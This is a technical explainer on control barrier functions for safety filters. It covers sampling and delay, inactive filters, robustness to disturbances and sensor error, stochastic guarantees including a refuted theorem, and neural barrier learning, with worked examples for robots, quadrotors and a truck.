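| Basis of the margin | Δt = 0.1 s | Δt = 0.01 s | Δt = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants, exponential bound | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz constants, straight-line bound | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Worst change over reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
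| Second derivative of h | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

Running the loop ten times faster makes the strip ten times narrower in the second and third rows and a hundred times narrower in the last. In simulation at ten updates a second, the vehicle turned away from its target under both Lipschitz margins. When Breeden and colleagues added a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through only with the second-derivative margin.

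There must also be a command that satisfies the tightened condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that one exists if, for some positive Γ and m, the actuators can achieve dh/dt ≥ −Γh + m at every safe state and Δt is at most the smaller of c/Γ and 2m/M, where M bounds the second derivative. The stopping-distance barrier for the mass and the wall leaves no room for a positive m, because full braking only just holds h constant at the boundary. The result therefore does not guarantee that a command exists for that barrier, however short the time step.

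### A condition on the next sample

A designer can also drop dh/dt and constrain the next sampled state directly:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c)h(present state)

This is a discrete-time barrier condition. For the point on a line, it becomes u ≥ −cx/Δt, which gives the cap on γ found above. In general, the condition has two drawbacks.

One difficulty with a discrete-time barrier condition is that it evaluates h at the next state, and h is usually curved, so the constraint is no longer linear in u. For example, a robot in a plane with dx/dt = u starts at (−0.5, 0) and must stay out of a disc of radius 0.25 centred at the origin. With Δt = 0.1 s, the command (5, 5) takes it to (0, 0.5) and the command (5, −5) takes it to (0, −0.5), both clear of the disc. The average of the two commands, (5, 0), takes it to the centre of the disc. The set of safe commands is therefore not convex, and the linear constraints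 of a quadratic program cannot describe it. Brunke and colleagues say that discrete-time barriers typically lead to nonlinear programs, which are harder to solve in real time, even when the model is linear in the command.

The discrete-time condition also does not constrain motion between samples. The command (10, 0) takes the same robot from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0), and h has the same value at both points. The command therefore satisfies the condition, although the robot passes straight through the disc.

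Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, address the first drawback and accept the second. Because the exact next state rarely has a formula, they approximate it with standard numerical methods. They prove "practical safety", meaning that for any distance R, however small, sufficiently short steps keep the sampled states in a set that contains the safe set and extends at most R beyond it. They argue that violations between samples can be inconsequential at high sampling rates and may not be detectable. That is reasonable for a pendulum that drifts slightly past an angle limit, but less so for a fast robot that could hit a thin obstacle between samples.

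Their optimization stays convex for machines modelled as chains of integrators, provided that h is concave in the last variable it depends on. The condition holds for staying inside an ellipse but not for staying outside a disc. The order of the approximation also matters. For a mass, a first-order prediction of the next position is p + vΔt, which does not contain the acceleration command u. A second-order prediction adds ½uΔt², so a barrier for position alone constrains u directly.

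Tests of the method used simulated pendulums, with time steps from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for a single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for a double one. Each run lasted ten seconds, and the runs for every step length started from hundreds of different states. The worst distance outside the safe set fell once the steps were short enough.

### Where the command has no influence on the barrier

The examples so far suggest that a fast enough loop solves the problem. Brunke and colleagues show a case in which a filter running 1,000 times a second still fails. They fitted a linear model to data from a real quadrotor:

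dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u

The safe set is the ellipse where h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂² ≥ 0, and the nominal controller always commands u = −0.1. In simulation, the system started at (0.5, −0.1) and left the safe set within 15 seconds while the filter was running.

The command changes h in proportion to x₂, so it has no influence on h where x₂ = 0. Brunke and colleagues trace the failure to these states, where the filter passes any nominal command. The failure arises at the left tip of the ellipse, (−0.874, 0), where the filter's command jumps. On the boundary just beside the tip, while the state is still moving left, the barrier condition requires u to be at least 0.011. At the tip, the condition places no limit on u, and the filter returns −0.1.

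Their equations also show why a faster loop doesn't remove the problem. In continuous time the state would creep towards the tip without reaching it, halving the remaining distance about every 0.7 seconds. The closer it gets, the more steeply the filter's command depends on x₂. Within about 0.00014 of the tip, a step of 0.001 seconds is too long and the command starts switching back and forth. With a loop ten times faster, the switching would still start, but ten times closer to the tip.

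Brunke and colleagues propose three repairs:

- Add a penalty that moves the command towards a known safe backup controller wherever the command's influence on h is small.
- Shift or rotate the safe set so that these states lie where the nominal controller is already safe. The new function may not be a valid barrier, so the designer has to check it again.
- Replace the ellipse with several straight-line barriers, each of which the command can always influence. The new set has to be convex, and every extra barrier adds a constraint to the program.

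They also flew a real quadrotor to demonstrate the problem and test the repairs. For the flights they centred the same ellipse on x₁ = 1.125, which limits x₁ to between 0.25 and 2.0 and its rate of change to 0.5 in either direction.

A second quadrotor experiment, in Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, compared a single barrier with several. With one barrier, the filter became inactive, the commands chattered and the quadrotor left the safe set. With several, the filter stayed active and the quadrotor remained inside. According to the same paper, the designer must set the input limits wide enough for the barrier condition to have a solution everywhere, but wherever the filter is inactive, those limits are the only restriction on the nominal controller.

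### When the program's solution is not Lipschitz

The theorem needs a Lipschitz controller so that the differential equation has a single solution. A zero-order hold meets that need in another way, because the command is constant between samples and the motion is unique whatever the filter computes. Steepness still matters, however. A result that Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig use allows the state to move between samples by at most

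−α(−d)/(LM)

where d is how far inside the boundary the designer places the filter's own safe set, L is the controller's Lipschitz constant and M bounds the influence of the command on h. Doubling the steepness L halves the movement allowed. A controller that jumps has no finite L, so the result allows it no movement at all.

The usual proofs that the program's solution is Lipschitz assume that the command can influence h at every state of the domain. A smooth barrier on a compact set breaks this assumption, because h has a maximum in the set and its gradient is zero there. This is inconvenient, since compactness also ensures that trajectories exist for all time. The failure at the maximum usually causes little trouble, because h is large there and the condition is slack. Failures at boundary states, such as the tip of the ellipse, cause more trouble.

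Input limits create another difficulty, which is why Ames and colleagues could not promise a Lipschitz controller for the car with limited brakes. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a machine has two commands, u₁ cannot exceed 1, and the barrier condition at a state s ≥ 0 reads

u₁ + s·u₂ ≥ 1 + s

If the nominal command is zero, the smallest command at s = 0 is (1, 0). At s = 0.001, u₁ has reached its limit, so u₂ must supply the missing 0.001. Each unit of u₂ contributes only 0.001, so u₂ must be 1, and the solution jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 1). If the right-hand side is 1 + s√s instead, u₂ equals √s near s = 0. The solution is then continuous but infinitely steep at s = 0, so it is not Lipschitz.

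In both versions, only commands with u₁ = 1 satisfy the condition at s = 0, and they satisfy it with equality. The strictness condition in the continuity result of Konda and colleagues rules out such states.

### Machines with no continuous safe controller

Sometimes no choice of program would help, because the machine has a valid barrier but no continuous controller that satisfies it. de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in the plane:

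dx/dt = x + u, with ‖u‖ = 1

The machine drifts away from the origin, and its thruster can push in any direction but always runs at full power. The safe set is the disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − ‖x‖². If the thruster pushes toward the origin when the machine is at distance r from it, then dh/dt = 2r(1 − r), which is never negative inside the disc. So h is a valid barrier on the disc.

On the edge of the disc, the thruster must point exactly at the centre, since any other direction lets the state out. The thrust direction therefore makes one full turn around the edge. If the controller were continuous over the whole disc, the direction would also have to make a full turn around every smaller circle with the same centre. But close to the centre a continuous direction is almost constant, so no such controller exists.

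de Sa and Ames prove a general version for compact safe sets whose Euler characteristic, a whole number that describes a set's shape, is not zero. (For a disc it is 1.) They use the fact that on such a set a continuous velocity field that never points outwards at the boundary must be zero somewhere. If a continuous safe controller exists, subtracting any field that does not point inwards at the boundary leaves a field of this kind, so some state and command must reproduce the subtracted field exactly. Subtracting the field x in the example requires x + u = x, and therefore u = 0, which this thruster cannot deliver.

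The obstruction arises because the thruster cannot throttle down. If it could, so that ‖u‖ ≤ 1, the controller u = −x would hold every state still. De Sa and Ames prove that with unlimited inputs, a smooth safe controller exists whenever the barrier condition holds with strict inequality throughout the safe set.

The other example is a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes, with the turning rates as commands. It can stay in any safe set by not turning. But if the set has non-zero Euler characteristic, no continuous controller can satisfy the barrier condition both inside the set and in a region around it. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the satellite will drift back towards such a set if it starts outside.

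A digital controller does not have to be continuous in the state, which helps with the thruster. Suppose the computer re-aims the thruster at the centre every 0.1 seconds and holds that direction in between. Near the centre the state overshoots by at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105. The thruster keeps reversing, but the state never leaves the disc, so the machine is safe.

### Late answers and failed solves

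A late command has the same effect as a long sampling step, because the actuators usually keep applying the old one. How long they can safely do so depends on the state and the gain. For the point with γ = 20, a command stays safe for 0.05 seconds. At 100 updates a second, the controller can miss four updates in a row, and the point reaches the wall at the time of the fifth.

A machine with inertia may have less room for delay. A mass 2.6 metres from the wall, approaching at 5 m/s with a braking limit of 5 m/s², needs 2.5 metres to stop. If its current command is zero and the command to brake arrives 33 milliseconds late, it coasts 16.5 centimetres and then hits the wall at 0.8 m/s despite full braking. That delay is the time of one update of the quadrotor's backup filter.

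A solver may also stop before it has fully converged. If its command violates the barrier condition by at most ε, then dh/dt ≥ −γh − ε, and a system that starts inside the set keeps h at or above −ε/γ. With a tight solver tolerance this error is tiny, and a small margin on h covers it.

The worst case is no answer at all, because the program has become infeasible or the software has crashed. The machine still needs a command, and the programmer has to decide in advance which one it gets:

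- The nominal command removes the filter at the moment when it matters most.
- A zero command is safe for a robot that stands still at zero input, but a mass that is moving towards a wall keeps moving.
- The last command is safe only for a limited time, as with a late answer.
- A backup manoeuvre such as full braking needs no solver, and it works if the machine is still in a state from which the manoeuvre succeeds.

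A filter with one barrier and no input limits can use the explicit formula from the first section instead of a solver. With more constraints, the controller applies the solver's solution if it arrives on time and the fallback otherwise. A proof has to cover both cases, including the time the software takes to detect a failure.

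## Forces missing from the model: bounded disturbances and random noise

The theorem requires the equation dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u to describe the machine exactly, but no equation does, because wind pushes the machine, brakes respond late and loads change. If these effects have a known limit, a barrier function still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. If they are random and have no limit, it guarantees safety only with some probability.

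### A push towards the wall

Take the point on a line again, with a wall at zero and h = x, and let an unknown push d add to its velocity:

dx/dt = u + d, |d| ≤ δ

The controller commands the fastest approach that the barrier condition allows, u = −γx. Suppose γ is 2 per second and the push is a steady 0.5 m/s towards the wall. At the wall the command is zero, so the push carries the point through. If the point starts 1 metre away, its position is x(t) = 1.25e^(−2t) − 0.25, and it crosses the wall after 0.8 seconds. It never gets more than 25 centimetres behind the wall, because at that depth the command is +0.5 m/s, which cancels the push.

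The push can lower dh/dt by at most δ, so it has the same effect as a solver that violates the barrier condition by up to δ. A point that starts inside the safe set therefore never falls below h = −δ/γ, which is −0.25 here. A point that starts below this level drifts back towards it.

Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. A safe set has it if, for every disturbance that never exceeds δ, the larger set h ≥ −ι(δ) is forward invariant, where ι is a class-K function. Because ι(δ) is zero without a disturbance and grows with δ, the property allows a disturbance to push the state out of the safe set, despite its name. For the point, ι(δ) = δ/γ. Romdlony and Jayawardhana introduced the term in 2016 for systems that must avoid a given set of unsafe states. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) restated the property for safe sets described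 by a barrier function.

Xu and colleagues assume that the barrier condition holds on an open set around C, and that either C is compact or solutions last for all time. They prove that a small enough persistent disturbance then leaves an enlarged set asymptotically stable, and that the enlargement grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance fades quickly enough as the state approaches C from outside, and vanishes at the boundary, C itself remains asymptotically stable. The proof establishes that a threshold for a "small enough" persistent disturbance exists but does not give its value.

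The stopping-distance barrier for the mass and the wall, h = p − v²/(2u_max), is valid on the safe set but fails the open-set requirement, because full braking can only hold h constant. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and a push of 0.5 m/s² acts towards the wall, a mass on the edge of the set at 5 m/s is 2.5 metres from the wall but needs 2.8 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. From the edge at 10 m/s, it hits at 3.2 m/s. The violation grows with the starting speed, so no enlargement of the safe set that depends on the push alone is big enough, and the set is not input-to-state safe. Computing the barrier with 4.5 m/s² of braking fixes this, because it leaves 0.5 m/s² to counter the push.

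### What a higher gain costs

For the point, raising γ from 2 to 20 per second shrinks the violation from 25 centimetres to 2.5. Nothing in the continuous-time model charges for this, because the point can move at any speed. (On a digital controller, sampling caps γ.)

The second-order barrier in the wall example uses ψ = v + α₁p and the condition dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. If a push changes the mass's acceleration by up to δ, applying the bound above twice gives ψ ≥ −δ/α₂ and then p ≥ −δ/(α₁α₂). On the edge of this enlarged set, the filter must command a braking acceleration of α₁|v| + δ, so the brakes are certain to suffice only up to a speed of (u_max − δ)/α₁. The table uses u_max = 5 m/s² and δ = 0.5 m/s².

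| Both gains (per second) | Farthest the mass can go past the wall | Highest speed at which the brakes always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cm | 4.5 m/s |
| 2 | 12.5 cm | 2.25 m/s |
| 4 | 3.1 cm | 1.1 m/s |

Doubling both gains cuts the violation to a quarter and halves the permitted speed.

### A correction that works even when no disturbance is present

A controller that is safe without disturbances can also let the state grow without bound under a constant one. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe because the state decays to zero. If a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, a state starting at x = 2 initially grows at a rate of 2 and reaches infinity after 0.69 seconds. Any constant disturbance above 0.5 also drives the state from x = 2 to infinity in finite time, because the factor x² amplifies the disturbance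 as x grows.

Their remedy adds the vector b = ∇h·g, the sensitivity of dh/dt to the command, to the controller's output. This raises dh/dt by ‖b‖², while the disturbance lowers it by at most ‖b‖δ. Completing the square shows that the net effect has a floor:

‖b‖² − ‖b‖δ = (‖b‖ − δ/2)² − δ²/4 ≥ −δ²/4

So the correction is strongest where the disturbance has the most influence, and it leaves only a constant that doesn't depend on the state. With α(h) = γh, h stays at or above −δ²/(4γ). In the example, b = −x² and γ = 1, so a disturbance of 1 can push the state no further than x = 2.25.

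That bound is loose. At x = 2, with the disturbance acting, the corrected system moves inwards at a rate of 14, so the state never leaves the original set. But the controller now commands −4 at x = 2 even without a disturbance, where it used to command zero. The proof assumes that the actuators can deliver the added command and that the disturbance enters through the same channel as the command, as an error in the brakes does.

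### A truck that braked late

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a full-size road tractor without its trailer. The safety rule set a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead that depended on both vehicles' speeds. The minimum was 21.5 metres when both were travelling at 16 m/s and 2 metres when both were stationary. The function h was the actual distance minus the minimum. To make runs comparable, the team streamed the same recorded motion of a hard-braking vehicle to the tractor each time, and computed h from the recorded data.

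In simulation, the nominal controller violated the rule and the barrier filter satisfied it. On the real truck, both consistently violated it because the model assumed that the truck accelerates as commanded. The recordings showed that the real acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as a disturbance and assumed a bound of δ = 4.5 m/s².

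They then added a correction like that of Kolathaya and Ames, divided by a function ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh). If λ is positive, the correction is strong near the boundary and weak far inside the set, where the truck doesn't need it. The guaranteed lower bound on h is the solution of h = −ε(h)δ²/(4γ), with γ = 0.1 per second. They ran the braking test three times for each of nine settings.

| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed floor for h (m) | Lowest h in the runs (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
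|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.09 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −151.9 | 2.99 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.02 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.45 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.27 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.6 | −1.03 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.6 | −0.86 | 3.1 |

The last column gives the increase over the intended 25 metres when both vehicles travel at a steady 16 m/s. Five of the nine settings kept the original rule, the most cautious by doubling the following distance.

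The guaranteed floors are far below the values of h in the runs. The rule requires only 2 metres at standstill, so any floor below −2 allows the truck to touch the vehicle ahead, and all nine floors are below −2. In the runs h never fell below −1.27, so the truck always stopped short. Alan and colleagues call the guarantees without λ "nearly meaningless". The settings (4, 0) and (0.8, 0.25) produced almost identical driving, although their floors are −202.5 and −7 metres respectively. The braking tests therefore could not have shown an engineer which setting had the stronger guarantee.

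Two of the proof's assumptions may not hold on a truck. The first is that the mismatch stays below 4.5 m/s², a bound Alan and colleagues estimated from their own runs. The mismatch comes from how the truck responds to commands, so it may be larger if the filter brakes harder or the truck pulls a loaded trailer. The proof also assumes that the actuators have no limits, but the filter can require hard braking. With both vehicles at 16 m/s, h = 0 and the leader braking at the assumed maximum of 10 m/s², the plain filter requires 5.3 m/s² of braking. The correction for ε₀ = 0.5 adds 3.2 m/s², for a total of about 0.87 g.

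### Subtracting the worst case

An engineer who wants to keep the original set, not an enlarged one, can build the worst case into the barrier condition. If an unknown term in the dynamics never exceeds p in size, it can lower dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖p. So the filter demands that much more of the part it can predict:

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h) + ‖∇h‖p

The ordinary barrier condition then holds even when the true term takes its worst value. For the point with γ = 2 and a push of up to 0.5 m/s, the condition is u ≥ −2x + 0.5, so at the wall the controller must always command a velocity of at least 0.5 m/s away from it. If the push never comes, a point that approaches as fast as the condition allows stops 25 centimetres short of the wall, which is as far as it could overshoot without the added 0.5.

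The proof now rests on p. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, work out what happens when the engineer's estimate is wrong. For the point, an estimate p̂ and a true bound p give

x ≥ (p̂ − p)/γ

If the engineer assumes 0.25 m/s and the true value is 0.5 m/s, the point can end up 12.5 centimetres behind the wall. If the engineer assumes 1 m/s, the point always stays at least 25 centimetres away. The same paper reports a simulation of an inverted pendulum, a 2-kilogram mass on a 1-metre rod, with a sideways force of up to 2 newtons. The pendulum stayed in its safe set with the correct bound, left it with half the bound, and used only a small part of it with twice the bound. The paper also tabulates ten published versions of the subtracted term. Some use a bound on the disturbance, some use a limit on how fast the unknown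 part can change between recorded data points, and some use an error band around an online estimate. Each version replaces the exact model with a different number, which someone has to justify.

A constant unknown, such as the mass of a payload, is easier to handle because the controller can estimate it while running. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) develops this approach. Older adaptive methods aim at stability, and the state may grow large while the estimate improves. Safety doesn't permit that, so the paper's guarantee needs a stronger assumption about how wrong the first estimate can be.

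A limit on peak size suits a steady wind better than an occasional shove, because a filter designed for the peak assumes that the shove never stops and may hardly let the machine move. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total effort of the disturbance over time. Consider a mass that can brake at 5 m/s², is 2.5 metres from a wall and is approaching it at 3 m/s. The mass could still stop from 5 m/s, so full braking prevents a collision if the pushes together add less than 2 m/s, however strong each one is. In a simulation of such a mass, the pushes exceeded the peaks that two conventional robust filters assumed, but stayed within the effort-based filter's budget. The mass collided under both conventional filters but not under the effort-based one. The proof covers the exact effort function, which Yu and Fan approximate by reinforcement learning, and they check the approximation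 only by experiment.

### Errors in the measured state

Unlike the push, which acts on the machine, a sensor error acts on the command, and a higher gain doesn't reduce its effect. Suppose the sensor places the point 10 centimetres farther from the wall than it is. The command becomes u = −γ(x + 0.1), and the point settles 10 centimetres behind the wall for every γ, though a larger γ gets it there sooner.

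*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most robust barrier conditions assume that the controller knows the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) drops this assumption with an approach similar to the worst-case term, requiring one command that satisfies the condition at every state consistent with the measurement. In the example of the point, the filter subtracts 10 centimetres from the reading. A command that works for every possible state may not exist. In a corridor narrower than twice the sensor error, for example, the readings allow positions that need opposite corrections. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined this condition with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Here too,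 somebody has to supply the error bound, which for a camera can depend on lighting and on what is in view.

### Noise without a bound

Engineers often model gusts, vibration and sensor noise as random, with no largest value. For the point this gives

dx = u dt + σ dW

where W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jostling. Over t seconds the noise moves the point by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ√t, independent of what came before. A normal distribution gives every displacement some probability, so no δ exists and input-to-state safety has nothing to work with. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) draws the same conclusion for models that move in steps. Under Gaussian noise forward invariance generally fails, and the paper studies the probability of leaving the set within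 K steps instead.

The natural way to extend the barrier condition is to apply it to the average rate of change of h. For one state variable that is

h′(x)·(f + gu) + ½σ²h″(x) ≥ −α(h)

The second term comes from the curvature of h. If h = 1 − x², noise lowers h on average, because a step in either direction from the peak at x = 0 reduces h. For h = x, the term is zero.

Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contained a theorem that a controller satisfying this condition, with α(h) = h, keeps the state in the safe set for all time with probability one. Clark later co-wrote a refutation, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which lists five papers that had used the theorem.

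Their counterexample sets u = 0, which makes x pure Brownian motion. The condition becomes 0 ≥ −x, which holds throughout the safe set, and strictly wherever x > 0. Yet Brownian motion wanders below zero. Once a path has touched zero, it is equally likely to be above or below zero at any later time, so the probability of having touched zero by time t is twice the probability of being below zero at time t. Starting from x = 1 with σ = 1, the probability of touching zero is 0.32 within 1 second, 0.75 within 10 seconds, and 0.92 within 100 seconds.

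The condition does not prevent this because it restricts only an average. The mean position over all paths is still 1 metre after 10 seconds, but by then three-quarters of the paths have reached or crossed the wall. The controller u = −x, which moves toward the wall as fast as the condition allows, does worse, with a 0.58 probability of reaching the wall within the first second.

### Where the proof went wrong

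The original proof compares h with a simpler random process that never exceeds a chosen level θ. It splits time into periods when h is alternately below and above θ, and shows by induction that the comparison holds in each one. This covers all time only if the total length of the periods is infinite.

For Brownian motion these periods have zero length, because once the path reaches θ, it crosses that level infinitely often within any interval, however short. The proof by So and colleagues starts from symmetry: at any fixed time after it reaches θ, however soon, the path is below θ with probability one half, so it crosses back immediately with probability at least one half. An event that depends only on the first instant of a Brownian path has probability zero or one, so this one has probability one. Every crossing time in the sequence is therefore the same instant, and the induction never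 gets beyond the first crossing.

A smooth path that crosses a level spends some time on the other side before coming back, so a period-by-period argument is much less risky for it. The mistake is hard to see because most readers picture a wandering path as smooth.

### Staying inside with probability one

Clark had used the same induction to make the same claim for a reciprocal barrier, such as B = 1/h, which becomes infinite at the boundary. Because So and colleagues could neither complete that argument nor find a counterexample, they proved the claim differently. They bound B from above by a process whose average grows at a steady rate, then use Doob's inequality, which limits the probability that such a process ever reaches a high level. The state cannot reach the boundary if B cannot become infinite.

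Written in terms of h, the reciprocal condition requires

average rate of change of h ≥ s²/h − h²α₃(h)

where s is the strength of the noise in h and α₃ is a class-K function. The term s²/h is what the refuted condition lacked. For the point with σ = 1, it requires a velocity away from the wall of about 10 m/s at a distance of 10 centimetres and about 100 m/s at 1 centimetre. Every real actuator reaches its limit somewhere before the wall.

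Unlimited commands keep the point from reaching the wall only if they grow fast enough as the point nears it. With σ = 1, the command u = 1/(2x) keeps the point from ever reaching the wall. The command u = 1/√x also grows without limit, but too slowly, and the point still reaches the wall with positive probability. At 1 centimetre from the wall, the two commands are 50 m/s and 10 m/s.

If the actuators limit the commanded speed to 5 m/s, the safest strategy is to move away from the wall at full speed for ever. Even then, the point reaches the wall with probability e^(−10), about one in 22,000, from 1 metre away, and with probability 0.37 from 10 centimetres away. In a bounded safe set, the point can't keep moving away for ever. If the noise acts in every direction and the commands are limited, every path eventually leaves the set, whatever the controller does, even though compactness ensures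 that the guarantee lasts for ever when there is no noise.

### Bounds for a limited time

The remaining task is to bound the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a stated time T. The usual method reverses the barrier, using a non-negative function B that is small at the start and at least 1 outside the safe set. If the expected value of B can't grow much by time T, B is unlikely to reach 1, so the system is unlikely to leave the safe set.

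For the point with u = 0, try B = e^(−kx), which is 1 at the wall and larger behind it. Noise makes its average grow at the rate ½k²σ², so e^(−½k²σ²t)·B has a constant average. Doob's inequality then says that the probability of reaching the wall by time T is at most e^(−kx₀ + ½k²σ²T), where x₀ is the starting distance. The best choice of k turns this into

P(exit by T) ≤ e^(−x₀²/(2σ²T))

The table compares the bound with the exact probability for x₀ = 1 and σ = 1.

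| Time | Exact probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.0016 | 0.0067 |
| 1 s | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 10 s | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The bound never underestimates the risk, but it is about four times too high where the risk is small and almost uninformative after 10 seconds. A command away from the wall lowers the risk. With u = 1 m/s and k = 2, the average of B stops growing, and the bound on the probability of ever reaching the wall is e^(−2), or about 0.14, which is also the exact probability.

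*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) lets the expected value of the barrier function B grow within limits and derives controllers that keep the probability of leaving the safe set below a level the user chooses. Its bound covers a whole set of starting states, so the worst starting state determines it. B is as hard to find as any other barrier function. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that several existing conditions require bounded functions. On an unbounded safe set, this rules out all non-constant polynomials, which are the easiest functions for computers to search.

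As a partial converse, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that if a system meets a finite-time safety requirement with some margin, a polynomial barrier function exists that certifies this.

Other designs balance the certainty of staying safe against actuator effort. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, give conditions for staying inside the safe set with probability one, and a separate barrier for calculating the probability when those conditions are too demanding. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) aims for a compromise between the reciprocal condition and the refuted one, and gives a worst-case estimate of the probability of staying safe. The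 paper reports that this estimate appears conservative for barriers of high relative degree.

The probability of leaving the safe set in a finite time should be stated with the length of that time. Suppose a machine begins each hour in an equally good state and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its safe set within the hour. Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year of continuous running, the probability of at least one exit is 63%.

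When the controller also works from an estimated state, the risk has two parts, which *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) bounds separately. The estimated value of h may fall below a chosen threshold, or it may stay above the threshold while the true value is negative. A larger initial margin reduces the first part exponentially, while longer horizons and less certain predictions increase it. Raising the threshold makes the second part smaller but the first part larger, so the designer has to divide the allowed risk between them.

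## A barrier learned by a neural network: training loss against proof

Every barrier so far came from a formula or from a solver that proves the inequalities as it searches. Neither method works well for machines with many state variables. A neural network can describe safe sets of almost any shape, and training one requires only states at which a computer can evaluate the barrier condition. But training yields only a candidate barrier, and proving it valid is a separate and often harder task.

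### Three penalties

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Robey, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, take their examples from trajectories on which a person or a trusted controller kept the machine safe. To state their loss, write q for the residual of the barrier condition:

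q(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x))

The command u satisfies the barrier condition at x exactly when q(x) ≥ 0. Also write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and for zero otherwise. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss adds up three penalties:

- [m₁ − h(x)]₊ at states labelled safe, where h should be positive
- [h(x) + m₂]₊ at states labelled unsafe, where h should be negative
- [m₃ − q(x)]₊ at states where the barrier condition should hold

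The positive constants m₁, m₂ and m₃ are safety margins. Robey and colleagues set u to the command that the expert gave at that state. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues use the best admissible command, which is easy to find because q is linear in u. They first train the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, then phase in the barrier condition.

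A rule based on position alone labels a mass safe even when it is too close to the wall to stop. A function that is positive at such states cannot satisfy the barrier condition at every state of its safe set. Safe states taken from recorded expert trajectories largely avoid this problem, because the expert kept the machine safe after reaching them.

A low loss also hides rare failures. If one sample in 10,000 violates the barrier condition by 1, it adds only 0.0001 to the average loss. Vertovec and colleagues use a smoothed version of [z]₊ that is positive for every z, so their loss is never exactly zero, even for a valid barrier.

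### Zero loss and a doomed state

Suppose that the loss does reach zero. The unstable system from the section on weak actuators, dx/dt = x + u with u between −1 and 1, shows what can still go wrong. The specification is x ≤ 2, and the largest set in which a controller can keep the state is x ≤ 1. Let the training samples lie 0.1 apart, with labels of "safe" up to x = 1 and "unsafe" above x = 2, and suppose that training produces

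h(x) = 1.05 − x

With α(h) = h and the strongest command, u = −1, the residual is q(x) = 2.05 − 2x. The last sample inside the set is x = 1, where q = 0.05. If the loss has no margins and imposes the barrier condition only at samples inside the set, all three penalties are zero.

At x = 1.03, between two samples, h is 0.02, so the state counts as safe, but q is −0.01. Even under the strongest command, the state leaves the set after half a second and passes the limit of 2 after 3.5 seconds. The condition fails only between 1.025 and 1.05, but a state that starts at 1.01, where the condition holds, drifts into that interval and also leaves the set.

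Even a large random sample of states can miss a sizeable region where the barrier condition fails. If 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a region all satisfy the condition, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most 0.03% of the region. In a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube with sides of 0.26 has that volume, so the failing states could span about a quarter of the range of every variable. The 0.03% bound also applies only to states drawn uniformly, whereas a controller tends to push a machine towards particular states, often along the boundary.

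### Covering the gaps between samples

Robey and colleagues close the gap with a short argument. Suppose that q changes by at most L per unit of distance when the command is fixed (L is its Lipschitz constant), that every state of the region lies within a distance ε of some sample, and that q is at least m₃ at every sample. Then at any state x, with the nearest sample at x_i,

q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − L‖x − x_i‖ ≥ m₃ − Lε

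This is at least zero if ε ≤ m₃/L. The expert's command at the sample therefore satisfies the barrier condition at every nearby state, so finitely many checks prove that the condition can be met at infinitely many states.

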